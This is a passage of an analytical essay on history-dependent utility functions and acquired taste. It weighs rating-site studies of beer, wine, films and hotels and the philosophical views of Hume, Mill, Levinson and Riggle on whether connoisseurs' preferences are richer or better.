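In an online exchange about whether utility functions suit human beings, one defender proposed building them from any model that predicts what a person will do. The defender would give the predicted action a utility of 1 and every other action a utility of 0, then assume that the person maximises utility. A critic replied that the original model would still contain all the useful information. The defender accepted that a specialised model may be better for a particular purpose, but valued a common format, which makes it possible to apply general theorems and compare very different agents, such as a person and a machine.

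The recipe works for the same reason that u(x, h) fits any series of choices when histories never repeat. A common format can be useful. For example, putting the novice and the connoisseur in one table lets us see that they disagree about B and C. But if every agent's function is a set of ones and zeros taken from some other model, we learn nothing from comparing the functions that we couldn't learn from comparing the models.

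Von Weizsäcker goes further than the critic. He thinks that saying someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla adds nothing to the observation that she chooses chocolate. In his view, economists instead need preferences to represent choices that a free society should respect whatever their causes, just as a ballot counts no matter why the voter marked it as she did. On this view, u(x, h) doesn't need to explain how anyone became a connoisseur.

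People who think of preferences as mental states will disagree, because a mental state can cause a choice and so help explain it. But they then need evidence of the state other than the choice itself. If our only reason for thinking a drinker cares about aroma is that she ordered C, her caring about aroma doesn't yet do much to explain the order.

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* gives an example of a taste that depends on history. He might prefer oranges to apples if, and only if, he has been eating apples all week. We could describe this with a function of the fruit and the history, or with one fixed ranking of whole weeks, in which five days of apples followed by two of oranges comes above seven days of apples.

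The ranking of whole weeks is easier to test, because it has to be the same on Monday as on Saturday. If Armstrong orders all his fruit on Monday, he should order oranges for the weekend. He points out that he might wrongly believe today that he will want apples tomorrow, and takes this as a reason to assess people's preferences over time instead of at a single moment. So one bad order wouldn't refute the fixed ranking. But if he predicted his boredom correctly and still ordered only apples, we could no longer say his ranking was the same on both days.

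Becoming a connoisseur may fail this test even when everyone's forecasts are accurate. A novice who thinks coffee tasting is a waste of time ranks a life without it above a life with it, and after years of tasting she may reverse that ranking. A function that depends on history can represent both rankings, but no fixed ranking of whole lives fits her at both stages.

Armstrong also suggests looking for a constant preference one level up, such as a wish to follow one's different tastes at different times. Economists call a preference about preferences a meta-preference. Hayashi (2025) gives a utility representation for several layers of meta-preferences and applies it to people who invest in acquiring a taste. Von Weizsäcker objects that economists who use meta-preferences assume the higher-level preferences are fixed, and so return to the approach they were trying to replace. A commenter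 on Armstrong's post expected a fair amount of real inconsistency in people's meta-preferences.

We can reasonably assume that something is fixed if we can test the assumption. For example, a drinker with a lasting wish to follow her changing tastes should keep choosing cafés with long menus, even in years when she orders the same coffee every day. But if our only evidence for the wish is that her taste changed, the wish explains no more than u(x, h) did.

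### What gives the function content

We can make a history-dependent utility function informative by measuring experience separately from the preferences it is supposed to explain, for example by counting the cups someone has drunk or the different coffees she has tried. Stigler and Becker's skill term meets this condition only if we can measure a drinker's skill without looking at her ranking of coffees. McAuley and Leskovec estimate beer raters' experience partly from their ratings, so a fair test of the model has to use ratings it wasn't fitted to.

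Counting cups also solves the problem that histories never repeat. If we treat all drinkers who have drunk between 500 and 550 cups as equally experienced, each of them makes many choices at that level, and we can check whether those choices are transitive. But we may be grouping people whose histories differ in ways that matter, such as how many different coffees they have tried.

We also need to limit how experience affects the ranking. If we can assign any utility to each of four coffees at each of ten levels of experience, we can choose 40 numbers to fit any set of complete and transitive rankings. Suppose instead that utility is mildness + S × aroma, as on the skill view, and that S starts at 0 and never falls as the number of cups grows. Then only four of the 75 rankings are possible, and they can occur in only one order. If a drinker reliably ranked the coffees A, C, B, D after 100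 cups and A, B, C, D after 500, the formula would be wrong for her.

Von Weizsäcker's assumption of adaptive preferences is less restrictive, but he still derives predictions from it. The more of a good someone has consumed, the more of it she should want now, other things being equal. Her response to a price change should therefore grow over time. If aromatic coffee became cheaper, she would buy a bit more of it at once and more still after getting used to it.

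He thinks the statistical research on habit formation supports this, but Day considers the work done by 1986 poorly suited to testing such questions. Purchases might also grow slowly because people take months to notice a lower price, or because they are discovering a taste they already had. Slow growth is therefore only weak evidence that people's tastes have changed, though it is evidence against the idea that they mostly tire of what they buy.

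New coffees provide a better test. A list of utilities for A, B, C and D has no number for a fifth coffee, E, but we can calculate one from a formula that uses mildness and aroma before anybody drinks it. Suppose E scores 0.4 for mildness and 0.5 for aroma. A drinker with S = 0.5 should give it 0.65, and a more experienced drinker with S = 2 should give it 1.4. Both give B a utility of 1, so the less experienced drinker should prefer B and the more experienced one should prefer E.

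If the more experienced drinker prefers B, either we have overestimated her skill or people don't simply add up mildness and aroma. We could offer her two new coffees that are equally mild but differ in aroma. The formula predicts that she should prefer the more aromatic one at any positive level of skill, so if she reliably chooses the other, a wrong estimate of her skill can't be the only problem.

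## Whether experienced people's preferences are in fact more complex

Much of the evidence on how experience changes real preferences comes from review websites, where some people rate beers or films for years. The largest such study discussed here, by McAuley and Leskovec, used about 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films. The data are relevant to most of the five changes described at the start: ties break, new attributes count, preferences reverse, gaps open, and feelings grow stronger or weaker. How much we can learn about each change depends on how McAuley and Leskovec analysed the ratings.

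### A separate formula for each level of experience

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest what a person might like next, often predict a rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + product's general appeal + match

The match is high when a product has the qualities that the rater likes. The program infers a few "latent dimensions" from the pattern of ratings and gives each rater and product a position on each dimension. If the dimensions were mildness and aroma, the match for a coffee would be its mildness times the rater's weight for mildness, plus its aroma times her weight for aroma.

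McAuley and Leskovec fitted a separate formula for each of five levels of experience, so every term could differ between a beginner and an "expert", meaning someone at the fifth level. Their program assigned each reviewer a level at each review. The assigned levels were those that best predicted the ratings, given that nobody could move down. Some reviewers started at the fifth level, and others never reached it.

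They tested the formulas on ratings they had held back. With a separate formula for each stage, the average squared error was 14% lower than with one formula for all stages on reviewers' most recent ratings, and 17% lower on a random sample. They also tested a version in which everyone moved to the next stage on the same dates, as they might if only fashions changed. Giving each reviewer their own stages made the error 10% lower than in that version on recent ratings and 13% lower on the random sample. So a reviewer's own stage predicts their ratings better than the date does.

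This is good evidence that people's ratings change as they gain experience, but it doesn't show that their preferences become more complex. The formula has five latent dimensions at every experience level. A new attribute could appear only as a weight rising from near zero, and the drop in error doesn't show whether that happened. Using more than five dimensions didn't improve predictions significantly, but McAuley and Leskovec used the same number of dimensions for every level. We could test for added attributes by letting that number vary by level and checking whether it takes more dimensions to predict experts' ratings than beginners'.

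### Do experts make finer distinctions?

If experience breaks ties, experts should consistently distinguish products that they once rated alike or roughly at random. Experts' ratings are indeed easier to predict than novices'. The table gives the average squared error of the predictions at three of the five experience levels. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because people use the rating scales differently on different sites.

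| Reviews | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer (BeerAdvocate) | 0.423 | 0.449 | 0.358 |
| Beer (RateBeer) | 0.494 | 0.533 | 0.300 |
| Food (Amazon) | 1.016 | 2.251 | 0.960 |
| Films (Amazon) | 0.688 | 1.062 | 0.675 |
| Wine (CellarTracker) | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.028 |

Experts were the easiest of the five levels to predict in every dataset except films, where they came second. People just below the top level were the hardest to predict in three of the five datasets, which McAuley and Leskovec take as a sign that people don't become experts smoothly. But part of the difference between experts and others may come from the method. The program assigned levels to reduce its prediction errors, and in most of the datasets the top level had the most reviews to train on.

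Experts also agree more with one another about the same product than amateurs do. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found this for wine in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, which compared ratings of 1,978 Bordeaux wines (counting each vintage separately) by 14 professional critics, some of them magazines, and 120 amateurs from the wine app Vivino. The average correlation between two critics' ratings was 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It was 0.27 between two amateurs and 0.36 between a critic and an amateur, so a random critic was a better guide to an amateur's taste than another random amateur was.

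If each person's ratings combine a shared taste with random error or a purely personal taste, and critics' ratings contain less of this error or personal taste, the correlation between a critic and an amateur should be about √(0.60 × 0.27), or 0.40. The actual figure is only a little lower, at 0.36. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that critics and amateurs could mostly share a taste that is easier to detect in the critics' ratings, rather than critics having a taste that amateurs lack.

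We could separate random error from personal taste by having people rate the same wine more than once, because personal taste should affect each rating in the same way. The winemaker Robert Hodgson did this with judges at the California State Fair, who unknowingly scored wine from the same bottle three times. Only about one judge in ten kept all three scores within a single medal class.

Wine judges can have real preferences even if their scores are noisy. Suppose a judge likes wine X slightly more than wine Y. Her scores average 90 for X and 88 for Y, and vary at random with a standard deviation of 3 points. She will score X above Y about 68% of the time. If she scores each wine 25 times, X will have the higher average about 99% of the time. If she had no preference, each wine would come out ahead about half the time, however often she tasted them.

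Noise does limit how fine a ranking we can attribute to her. If she liked X only 0.2 points more than Y, she would score X higher about 52% of the time, and it would take thousands of tastings to distinguish this from a tie. A reviewer who ranks a hundred wines without ties after tasting each once has probably put many of them in an order she wouldn't repeat.

On a website, people may also agree because they copy one another. BeerAdvocate and RateBeer both display a beer's current average on its page. In *When Sheep Shop*, Lederrey and West (2018) looked at beers whose first rating was very high on one of these sites and very low on the other. The second rating was on average half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first was high, and some effect remained after 20 or more ratings. Because they compared the same beer on both sites, its quality can't explain the difference.

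Copying could explain why experts agree more only if experts copy more than beginners do. It also fits poorly with experts' more extreme ratings of the best and worst beers, because copying the displayed average would pull ratings towards it.

### Labels and blind tasting

A bigger worry is that experts may be ranking names and prices. *Estimating the Effect of the Order of Information Revelation on Purchases* (Gustafson, 2008) reviews several experiments on how labels affect taste. In one from 1964, beer drinkers no longer preferred their favourite brands when they tasted the beers blind. In another, by Hilke Plassmann and colleagues, people liked the same wine much more when they thought it cost $90 rather than $10. Brain scans also showed more activity in an area associated with pleasure when the stated price was higher.

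In an experiment with beer and balsamic vinegar, knowing about the vinegar seems to have changed how the beer tasted to people. Those who knew before they drank it liked it less than those who found out afterwards or never found out. If the knowledge had affected only what people were willing to say, it should have had the same effect after the tasting as before. This makes it less likely that people generally just say what they think they ought to say, although they might have done so about expensive wine.

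These experiments don't show that connoisseurs are especially easy to fool. But a connoisseur knows more names and prices than a novice, so labels can lead her to prefer one wine to another when flavour alone would leave her indifferent. We could still represent her ranking with a utility function by treating "X at $90" and "X at $10" as different options. She might then have a complete and transitive ranking of labelled wines even though she can't tell some of them apart by taste.

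In 2008, Robin Goldstein and colleagues reported on more than 6,000 blind tastings in which people on average liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones. Tasters with wine training didn't show this pattern, and may have liked the expensive wines a little more. This counts against the idea that price is a good guide to what most people will enjoy. It doesn't show that untrained tasters lack fine-grained preferences, since someone can rank wines consistently in an order unrelated to price.

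There is good evidence that experienced raters are more predictable and agree more with each other. It's reasonable to infer that many of them have also come to prefer some flavours over others they once liked equally, but establishing this would require repeated blind tastings by the same people before and after they gained experience. The study in which Indonesian tasters tried doenjang four times comes close to such a test, although four tastings provide little experience.

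### More words and more attributes

The text of reviews may also show what experts pay attention to. In *Item Recommendation with Evolving User Preferences and Experience*, Mukherjee, Lamba and Weikum (2017) modelled both the ratings and the text of 12.7 million reviews of beer, films, restaurants and news. Like McAuley and Leskovec, they used up to five levels of experience and let people move only upwards. At the lowest level, typical words about the taste of beer included "bad" and "dull". "Sweet" and "bitter" appeared at the second level, and "dark fruits" and "coffee roasted vanilla" at the fifth.

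Using the text reduced the average squared prediction error by about 4% on BeerAdvocate and 8% on RateBeer, compared with McAuley and Leskovec's model. So the text contains information about people's ratings that their earlier ratings don't.

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured experience without their model, by sorting BeerAdvocate reviewers into five groups by the points the site gave them. The further apart two groups were in points, the more they differed in vocabulary and in which topics seemed to affect their ratings. This is some evidence that experts weigh things differently. However, the site gives points partly for likes from other users, so the top group may include people who are good at writing reviews as well as those who are good at tasting beer. The model also uses 20 topics for beer at every level of experience, so it can't show that the number of topics grows with experience.

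Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, in *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, measured how many attributes reviewers mention by counting how many of 50 common nouns from TripAdvisor hotel reviews, such as "room", "lobby" and "location", appeared in each review. Reviewers at the site's lowest two levels mentioned 5.7 on average, and those at the highest two mentioned 7.7. The experts' reviews were also about 50% longer, which may account for much of this 35% difference. And a reviewer may mention the lobby without caring about it when she chooses a hotel.

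Having words for a product's features may itself affect preferences. In a 1996 study of "consumption vocabulary", Patricia West, Christina Brown and Stephen Hoch found that people given such a vocabulary had better-defined and more consistent preferences than people who weren't. This fits Dietrich and List's suggestion that a novice might lack the concept of aroma as something separate from strength. But words could also help people apply their existing preferences more consistently.

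The evidence is therefore strong that experienced reviewers say more and use more specific words, but weaker that more attributes affect their rankings. Alan could write a long review about tangerine without tasting any, and regular readers of beer reviews may learn the expected phrases before they learn to taste the flavours. We could check by asking experts to describe unlabelled beers and seeing whether other experts can match the descriptions to the beers. If they can, the words refer to something in the beer. We would still have to find out whether beers that differ only in that attribute get different ratings.

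### Training people to like more things

Teaching people to tell flavours apart might be enough to change what they like. The closest evidence is from *Cognitive and affective reflection increases appreciation for less preferred subcategories* (Crolic and Janiszewski, 2023), which tested "appreciation training" in six studies. The training encourages people to reflect on an experience instead of going with their first reaction. It increased how much people liked and consumed kinds of things they usually avoid, such as types of music they didn't prefer.

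Crolic and Janiszewski illustrate the training with a pinot grigio drinker who is learning to like chardonnay. She might learn to notice a buttery note and associate it with freshness. She might learn that the oak she already notices suggests longer ageing and higher quality. Or she might come to think of a light wine as delicate rather than flavourless. Only the first lesson teaches her to taste something new, and it also gives her a reason to like it. So this kind of training can't show whether better discrimination by itself changes liking.

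An earlier experiment they describe suggests that people can come to like something more without getting better at discriminating. People who had practised eating raisins mindfully, attending to how they looked, felt, smelled and tasted, later gave higher ratings to disliked foods such as anchovies and Brussels sprouts. They hadn't eaten these foods during the experiment, and practising on raisins wouldn't have taught them to distinguish one anchovy from another.

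Liking more kinds of things can also make a ranking coarser. If the pinot grigio drinker comes to like chardonnay just as much, her strict preference becomes a tie. This may be good for her, but it is close to the opposite of a refinement.

We could test discrimination alone by training people to pick the odd cup out of three, without naming any flavours or saying that any coffee was good. Before and after the training, these people and an untrained group would choose blind between A and B several times. If more of the trained group than the untrained group developed a steady preference, discrimination alone would be enough to break a tie. If the trained people could now tell A from B every time but still didn't care which they got, they would be a good example, for the attribute view, of people who notice an attribute that doesn't count for them.

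### Have anyone's preferences reversed?

Rating sites are a poor place to look for reversals, because people seldom rate the same thing twice. McAuley and Leskovec's model assumes for simplicity that each person reviews each product only once, and Mukherjee and colleagues also say that repeat reviews are rare. We might see that someone gave a lager four stars in 2005 and an ale five stars in 2010, but not how she would have ranked the two in either year.

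We can instead compare beginners' average ratings with experts'. On RateBeer, these differ by up to half a star in either direction, which is enough to change the order of some beers. But McAuley and Leskovec found hardly any products that beginners liked and experts disliked, or the reverse. Beginners already tended to favour strong ales over lagers, and experts just favoured them more. This looks more like a change in the strength of preferences than a widespread reversal, although averages can hide reversals that cancel out. If half of drinkers switched from preferring coffee B to preferring coffee C and the other half switched the other way, both coffees' average ratings could stay the same.

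The groups may also differ because of who stays. McAuley and Leskovec found that reviewers who gained experience slowly were more likely to leave the site, so people who tried strong ales and did not enjoy them may be missing from the experts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a paper about people who judge AI models' answers, explains how to separate this effect from changes in individual judges. If only the mix of judges changes, each judge should remain equally strict, whereas if people adapt to better models, the same judge should become harsher about an unchanged model. People who arrive later should also be harsher from their first vote, because they have already got used to better models elsewhere. The same approach would work for beer if people rated the same lager every year.

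Recent work on recommender systems hasn't settled whether preferences reverse. *MEMOIR* (2026) reports that the typical Amazon reviewer of electronics and clothing reviews only new products in each period, and that the categories also shift a great deal. The paper treats this as evidence that preferences keep evolving, but someone who reviews a camera in spring and a coat in autumn needn't have changed her mind about either. The paper's system, which is designed to follow such changes, ranked products better than a rival system for the users whose behaviour shifted most and those whose behaviour shifted least, but worse for the half in between.

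*Textual User Taste* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with computer-written profiles of people's tastes hardly changing over a week. But about 94% of the information used to write the profiles hadn't changed either, so the result mainly tests whether the program gives consistent answers. The paper doesn't test how the profiles respond to real changes in preference, leaving that for later work.

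Music provides slightly better evidence, because researchers can track what people listen to over time. In *Familiarizing with Music* (2025), listeners who said they were more interested in unfamiliar music had somewhat more varied tastes after six months (a correlation of 0.19), but from then on the variety of their listening didn't change at a significantly different rate from other listeners'. Some people may have broad tastes from the start, and a study that compared people at a single moment could make this look like the result of experience.

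In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) chose varied electronic music and sent it to 110 people every day for 12 weeks. Most of these people hadn't known or liked the genre much, and they became more open to listening to it. Some may have come to prefer an evening of electronic music to something they used to choose over it, which would reverse their earlier preference. But people can become more open to a genre without ranking its tracks more finely, so greater openness alone wouldn't count as a connoisseur effect.

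So this evidence only weakly supports a reversal caused by added complexity, like the one between B and C. Such reversals may well be common, since people often say they have come to like something they once found unpleasant. To confirm one, we'd need to see the same person change their ranking of the same pair, and some sign that a new attribute caused the change.

### Liking complicated things

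Experts' favourite beers include strong ales and lambics, which are sour Belgian beers. Many drinkers would call these more complex than lager, so experts may be moving towards more complex drinks. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like things more as they get more complex, but only up to a point, because very simple things are boring and very complex ones are hard to take in. If experience makes complex beers easier to take in, drinkers should come to prefer more complex beers as they gain experience.

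A person can prefer complex things and still have simple preferences. Someone who always chooses the plainest beer and someone who always chooses the most complex one both rank beers by a single attribute, their complexity. If a drinker's favourite level of complexity rises, she could reverse many of her old preferences while her ranking stays as simple as before.

We can test whether complexity is all that matters to experts by holding it fixed. Suppose drinkers judge two ales to be equally complex, but one tastes of citrus and the other of coffee. If an expert cares only about complexity, she should be indifferent between them, as a beginner might be. If she reliably prefers one, something else matters to her too.

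### Stronger or weaker feelings

It's unclear whether experience makes people's ratings more or less extreme. McAuley and Leskovec found that experts' ratings were more extreme than beginners' for beers, foods and films, but not for wines. They also found that the overall spread of ratings was about the same in both groups, which is evidence against the explanation that beginners just use less of the scale for everything.

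Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite for hotels. In 39,203 TripAdvisor reviews of 60 hotels, novices' ratings averaged 1.59 stars from the middle of the five-star scale, and top-level reviewers' ratings averaged 1.33. Experts rated the best hotels lower than novices did and mediocre ones higher. Nguyen and colleagues also followed 657 frequent reviewers through about 75,000 reviews and found that their ratings became less extreme as they wrote more, so the difference isn't only because different people become experts.

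Their explanation is that experts consider more attributes. Suppose a hotel deserves five stars for location, five for its beds, four for service and two for breakfast. A novice who thinks only about location and beds gives it five stars, while an expert who averages all four gives it four. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues asked 216 people to remember a good or bad restaurant meal and rate it on either two or six attributes before giving an overall rating. Overall ratings were closer together among those who rated six. Good meals averaged 4.36 stars among people who rated two attributes and 4.12 among those who rated six. Bad meals averaged 3.00 and 3.24, a difference that could easily be chance.

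This shows that considering more attributes can change a rating, as Nguyen and colleagues' explanation requires. But another of their experiments suggests that practice with the rating scale may also account for some of the experts' restraint. They asked 215 people to rate either two or five restaurants they had visited, and then to rate a meal from a written description. Those who had rated five restaurants gave less extreme ratings, and three extra ratings are unlikely to have made them connoisseurs.

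Film raters seem to become stricter about nearly all films as they gain experience. In *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025) used ratings from IMDb and MovieLens and measured experience by how many ratings a person had posted. Experienced users chose better films, as measured by Academy Awards and nominations, but rated more than 98% of films lower than novices did. Better choices raise a person's average rating and strictness lowers it, which may help explain why McAuley and Leskovec found no significant difference between the average ratings of beginners and experts.

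Better films attract stricter raters, so a site's average ratings understate their quality. When Bondi and colleagues corrected for this, more than 8% of comparisons between two films reversed. These rankings combine many people's ratings, so they can reverse without anyone changing her mind, since an expert who rates every film half a star lower still ranks them in the same order.

These studies disagree partly because they define experts differently and study different goods. Even if they agreed, the spread of star ratings wouldn't tell us much about strength of feeling, because people can use the same five stars differently as they gain experience. An experimenter could learn more by asking beginners and experts with similar incomes, in a blind tasting, how much more they would pay for their favourite beer than for their least favourite. Experts might offer a larger difference because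 they feel more strongly. They might also have learned what good beer usually costs, so the experimenter would need to choose beers whose prices the experts didn't know.

### Gaps look like ties or noise

Star ratings can't show whether experience makes people unable to rank some items against each other, even if people rate the same items twice. A connoisseur who can't rank a Riesling against a Burgundy might give the Riesling four stars and the Burgundy five today, then do the reverse next month, and the reversal would look like noise.

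We could distinguish a gap from a noisy tie by repeating the small-improvement test many times with blind choices. Suppose she chooses between the Riesling and the Burgundy 100 times, over many days, and picks each about half the time. We then find a better vintage of the Burgundy, which she chooses over the ordinary one 68% of the time. If the Riesling and the ordinary Burgundy are tied and her choices are noisy, she should also choose the better Burgundy over the Riesling about 68% of the time. If she chooses it over the Riesling only about half the time, that suggests a gap.

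If learning about wine leaves people unable to rank some wines, connoisseurs should have more pairs like this than novices do. A novice who judges only by freshness should respond to any improvement in freshness that she can taste. But the experimenter couldn't just count inconsistent choices, because a novice might choose inconsistently out of carelessness and a connoisseur because she can't rank the wines.

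## Whether the connoisseur is better off

Suppose experience has made a coffee drinker's preferences more complex. We can't tell from either her old utility function or her new one whether the new one is an improvement. If she switches from B, the mild and flat coffee, to C, the bitter and aromatic one, she is worse off by the novice's ranking and better off by the connoisseur's. Comparing the utility numbers doesn't help, because we can rescale each stage's utilities separately.

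A pure refinement, in which experience only breaks the novice's ties, is less of a problem. The connoisseur's favourite on any menu would also be among the novice's favourites, so the novice would never object to the connoisseur ordering for her. But the connoisseur might still enjoy her coffee less than the novice did. To say whether she is better off, we need a standard from outside both rankings. People who think she is better off may mean that she gets more pleasure, that she gets more of what she wants, or that she appreciates coffee more accurately.

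### What the key in the cask proves

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, defends the idea of accurate appreciation with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen judge a large cask of wine to be good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

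The key proves that both men tasted something real, and that each missed what the other noticed. It doesn't prove that the wine would have been better without the key, since someone with an equally fine palate might like a trace of iron. To justify calling the taste a flaw, Hume appeals to general rules about what pleases and displeases people, which critics learn by observing qualities on their own and in a strong form.

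If a drinker can't taste the iron in a wine, we could give her a glass with enough iron that she notices and dislikes it, then show her that the first wine also contains some. Hume thinks she should conclude that the fault lies in her own palate. This argument might persuade a novice, because it appeals to her own taste instead of the critic's. But her reaction to a strong flavour doesn't always show how she should react to a weak one. For example, a spoonful of salt ruins a soup that a pinch would improve. And if the novice and the connoisseur disagree even about strong aromas, the argument has no shared reaction to start from.

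A blog post in The Chronicle of Higher Education contrasts taste with carpentry. People who know nothing about carpentry can see whether a house stands up, but outsiders have no similar way to check a connoisseur's claim that one espresso is better than another. The blogger complains that, unlike in Hume's story, "we never actually find the key".

Hume's answer is to trust the joint verdict of "true judges", who combine good sense, delicate perception, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Long experience provides the practice and usually the comparison, but not necessarily the other three. An experienced wine drinker can still be prejudiced, for example if she likes a wine more because she thinks it cost $90.

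Some critics accuse Hume of arguing in a circle, by defining good art as what true judges approve and true judges as people who approve good art. In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) replies that Hume has a way of identifying good art that doesn't depend on the judges. Hume does point out that Homer pleased Athens and Rome 2,000 years ago and still pleased Paris and London in his own day. A judge who sees nothing in Homer would have to explain that lasting appeal. This test would be hard to apply to a particular coffee, which doesn't last long enough for later generations to taste it.

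Hume also thinks some differences between good judges are blameless. A reader might love Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and be right each time. The drinker who weighs aroma against mildness differently at 30 and at 50 may be like this reader. By Hume's standard, learning to notice aroma improved her taste, but giving it more weight may not have.

### Asking people who know both

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, suggests a test that seems to favour the connoisseur. To find out which of two pleasures is more desirable, we should ask people who have experienced both, and go with the majority if they disagree. He mainly wanted to compare mental pleasures with bodily ones, but he thought this was also the only way to find out which of two sensations is more intense, so we can apply his test to two coffees. The novice drinks C without noticing its aroma, so she knows only how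 coffee tastes to a novice. The connoisseur used to be a novice, so she seems to know how it tastes to both.

Mill's judges must also be equally able to enjoy both pleasures, and the connoisseur may not be. She remembers liking B, but when she drinks it now she notices what is missing. Mill discusses only the loss of the ability to enjoy higher pleasures, which he calls a "very tender plant" that dies without use. He thinks people who settle for lower pleasures have usually lost this ability. The ability to enjoy plain coffee could be lost just as easily.

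In a guidebook to Mill, Crisp (1997) discusses a similar objection from the philosopher Alan Ryan, that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" can't judge the attractions of a debauched life. Crisp replies that many of the philosophers he knows enjoy physical pleasures. Some coffee experts probably also still enjoy instant coffee, so they could serve as judges. But they would be an unrepresentative panel, because people who kept their old pleasures lost the least by training, and people who trained and got little out of it might not be on the panel at all.

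Even a good panel of judges could be mistaken. Crisp argues that, for Mill, the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better but doesn't make it better, just as calling a sensation intense doesn't make it intense.

Mill goes further and claims that judges wouldn't give up some pleasures for any quantity of others. Crisp illustrates this with a soul in heaven who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, and the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasures simply add up, a long enough oyster life is better, but Mill can choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lives.

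This is the same strict priority as that of the drinker who puts any gain in aroma ahead of any gain in mildness, and it has similar drawbacks. Crisp points out that someone who consistently followed Mill's judges would keep reading philosophy as long as she enjoyed it properly at all, and have a gin and tonic only when she was no longer capable of philosophy. It is hard to believe that one cup of A is worth more than any number of cups of B. More plausibly, the better drink gives more pleasure per minute.

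A finer pleasure can be the worse choice because of what comes with it. Crisp gives an example with whisky when he explains the views of Mill's predecessor Jeremy Bentham. Suppose a minute of drinking Bell's, a blended whisky, is worth 1 unit of pleasure and a minute of Lagavulin, a single malt, is worth 2. Three minutes of each are then worth 3 and 6. But if taking the host's Lagavulin causes a guest four minutes of embarrassment at −1 a minute, the Lagavulin is worth only 2 overall, and he should have the Bell's.

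### Why a contented novice should care

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson defends a version of Hume's view, but he asks why someone content with lesser works should care what "ideal critics", his name for true judges, enjoy. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, explains that for Levinson, a work is valuable because it can give rewarding experiences to ideal critics, who are people who can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time. If a novice doesn't enjoy what they enjoy, she is probably missing something she would find rewarding if she learned to appreciate it.

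She might also care because the critics can help her choose. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, which draws on Levinson, treats a standard of taste as a way of predicting which works will please us most. The comparison of critics' and amateurs' ratings of Bordeaux gives this some support. But this is only a reason for the novice to read reviews, not to become a critic, and a friend who likes the same wines might help her even more.

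If she already enjoys B as much as the critics enjoy A, it isn't clear what she would gain by training. Someone defending Levinson has to say either that the critics' enjoyment is greater, which is hard to measure, or that it is better because they are responding to something worth appreciating.

Levinson also worried that if everybody perfected their taste, they would all like the same things and lose their distinct "aesthetic personalities". He answered that ideal critics would still have different histories, prefer different works among those that are equally good, and experience the same work differently. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects that Levinson defines an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, so differences in history or experience can't make it unique. Riggle also doubts that uniqueness matters much, since people are usually delighted to meet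 someone who loves the same music.

Riggle thinks people should worry about losing the things they love. His example is Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic called Oscar promises him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted, but he fears that if he had Oscar's sensibility, he would no longer feel the same way about Radiohead. Riggle thinks this would be a real loss, because the works people love often express their ideals or their sense of who they are.

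Oscar could reply that Oliver can love Mozart as well. Riggle doubts that anyone can love everything that deserves it. He mentions Marty Friedman, a former guitarist of the heavy metal band Megadeth, who lost interest in metal, became passionate about Japanese pop, learned Japanese and moved to Japan. One musician's career isn't much evidence, and Riggle accepts that people should sometimes give up an attachment. Few drinkers are as attached to a coffee as Oliver is to Radiohead. But someone might be that attached to the thin coffee her grandmother used to make, and after a tasting course she might only be able to taste how thin it is.

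### Whether experts feel less

*Emotionally Numb* (Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren, 2021) gives evidence that experts respond with weaker emotion. It uses more than 6 million observations of over 700,000 consumers of films, photography, wine and beer. A program measured the emotion in reviews by scoring words from 0 to 9. According to *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (Kellogg Insight, 2021), an article from Rucker and Nordgren's business school, "loved" scores 8.26 and "enjoyable" scores 6.58, so a review with both words gets the average, 7.42.

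On the film site Rotten Tomatoes, professional critics' reviews scored 0.126 points lower than ordinary viewers' reviews, after adjusting for factors such as length and positivity. This gap is small. If every review were one word, it would amount to one critic in 13 writing "enjoyable" where a viewer wrote "loved".

Critics might be less emotional to begin with, so Rocklage and colleagues also followed individual wine and beer drinkers over time. The drinkers' tasting notes became less emotional with each drink they reviewed, whether or not they liked it. This makes it less likely that the difference comes only from who becomes an expert. But someone writing her 500th tasting note may also use fewer superlatives because she has already used them so often.

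In one experiment, 601 people chose adjectives from a list to describe six photographs. Half then took a short course on photography and half took one on wine tasting, and everyone described six more photographs. People who took the photography course and said they had judged the new pictures as an expert might chose words that were about 0.1 points less emotional than before. Scores hardly changed for the wine group or for people who took the photography course but said they hadn't applied it, so the drop wasn't simply due to duller pictures in the second set. But the experimenters didn't assign people to apply the lessons, and some may have concluded that they had judged like experts because the pictures moved them less.

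In another experiment, 196 people described photographs, and those who considered themselves more expert used less emotional words. The difference disappeared among people asked to focus on their feelings. The instructions may have made these experts feel more, or just choose more emotional words. If they did feel more, the numbness does little harm, because a connoisseur could analyse the first sip and then stop analysing.

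Weaker emotion in a review also doesn't show that the reviewer enjoyed the thing less or got less value from it. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, the program measures how much an attitude is based on emotion, not how positive it is. "Enchanting", for example, counts as more emotional than "impeccable", but a taster may enjoy an impeccable wine just as much. Rucker told Fortune (2021) that experts may become less passionate in how they express things.

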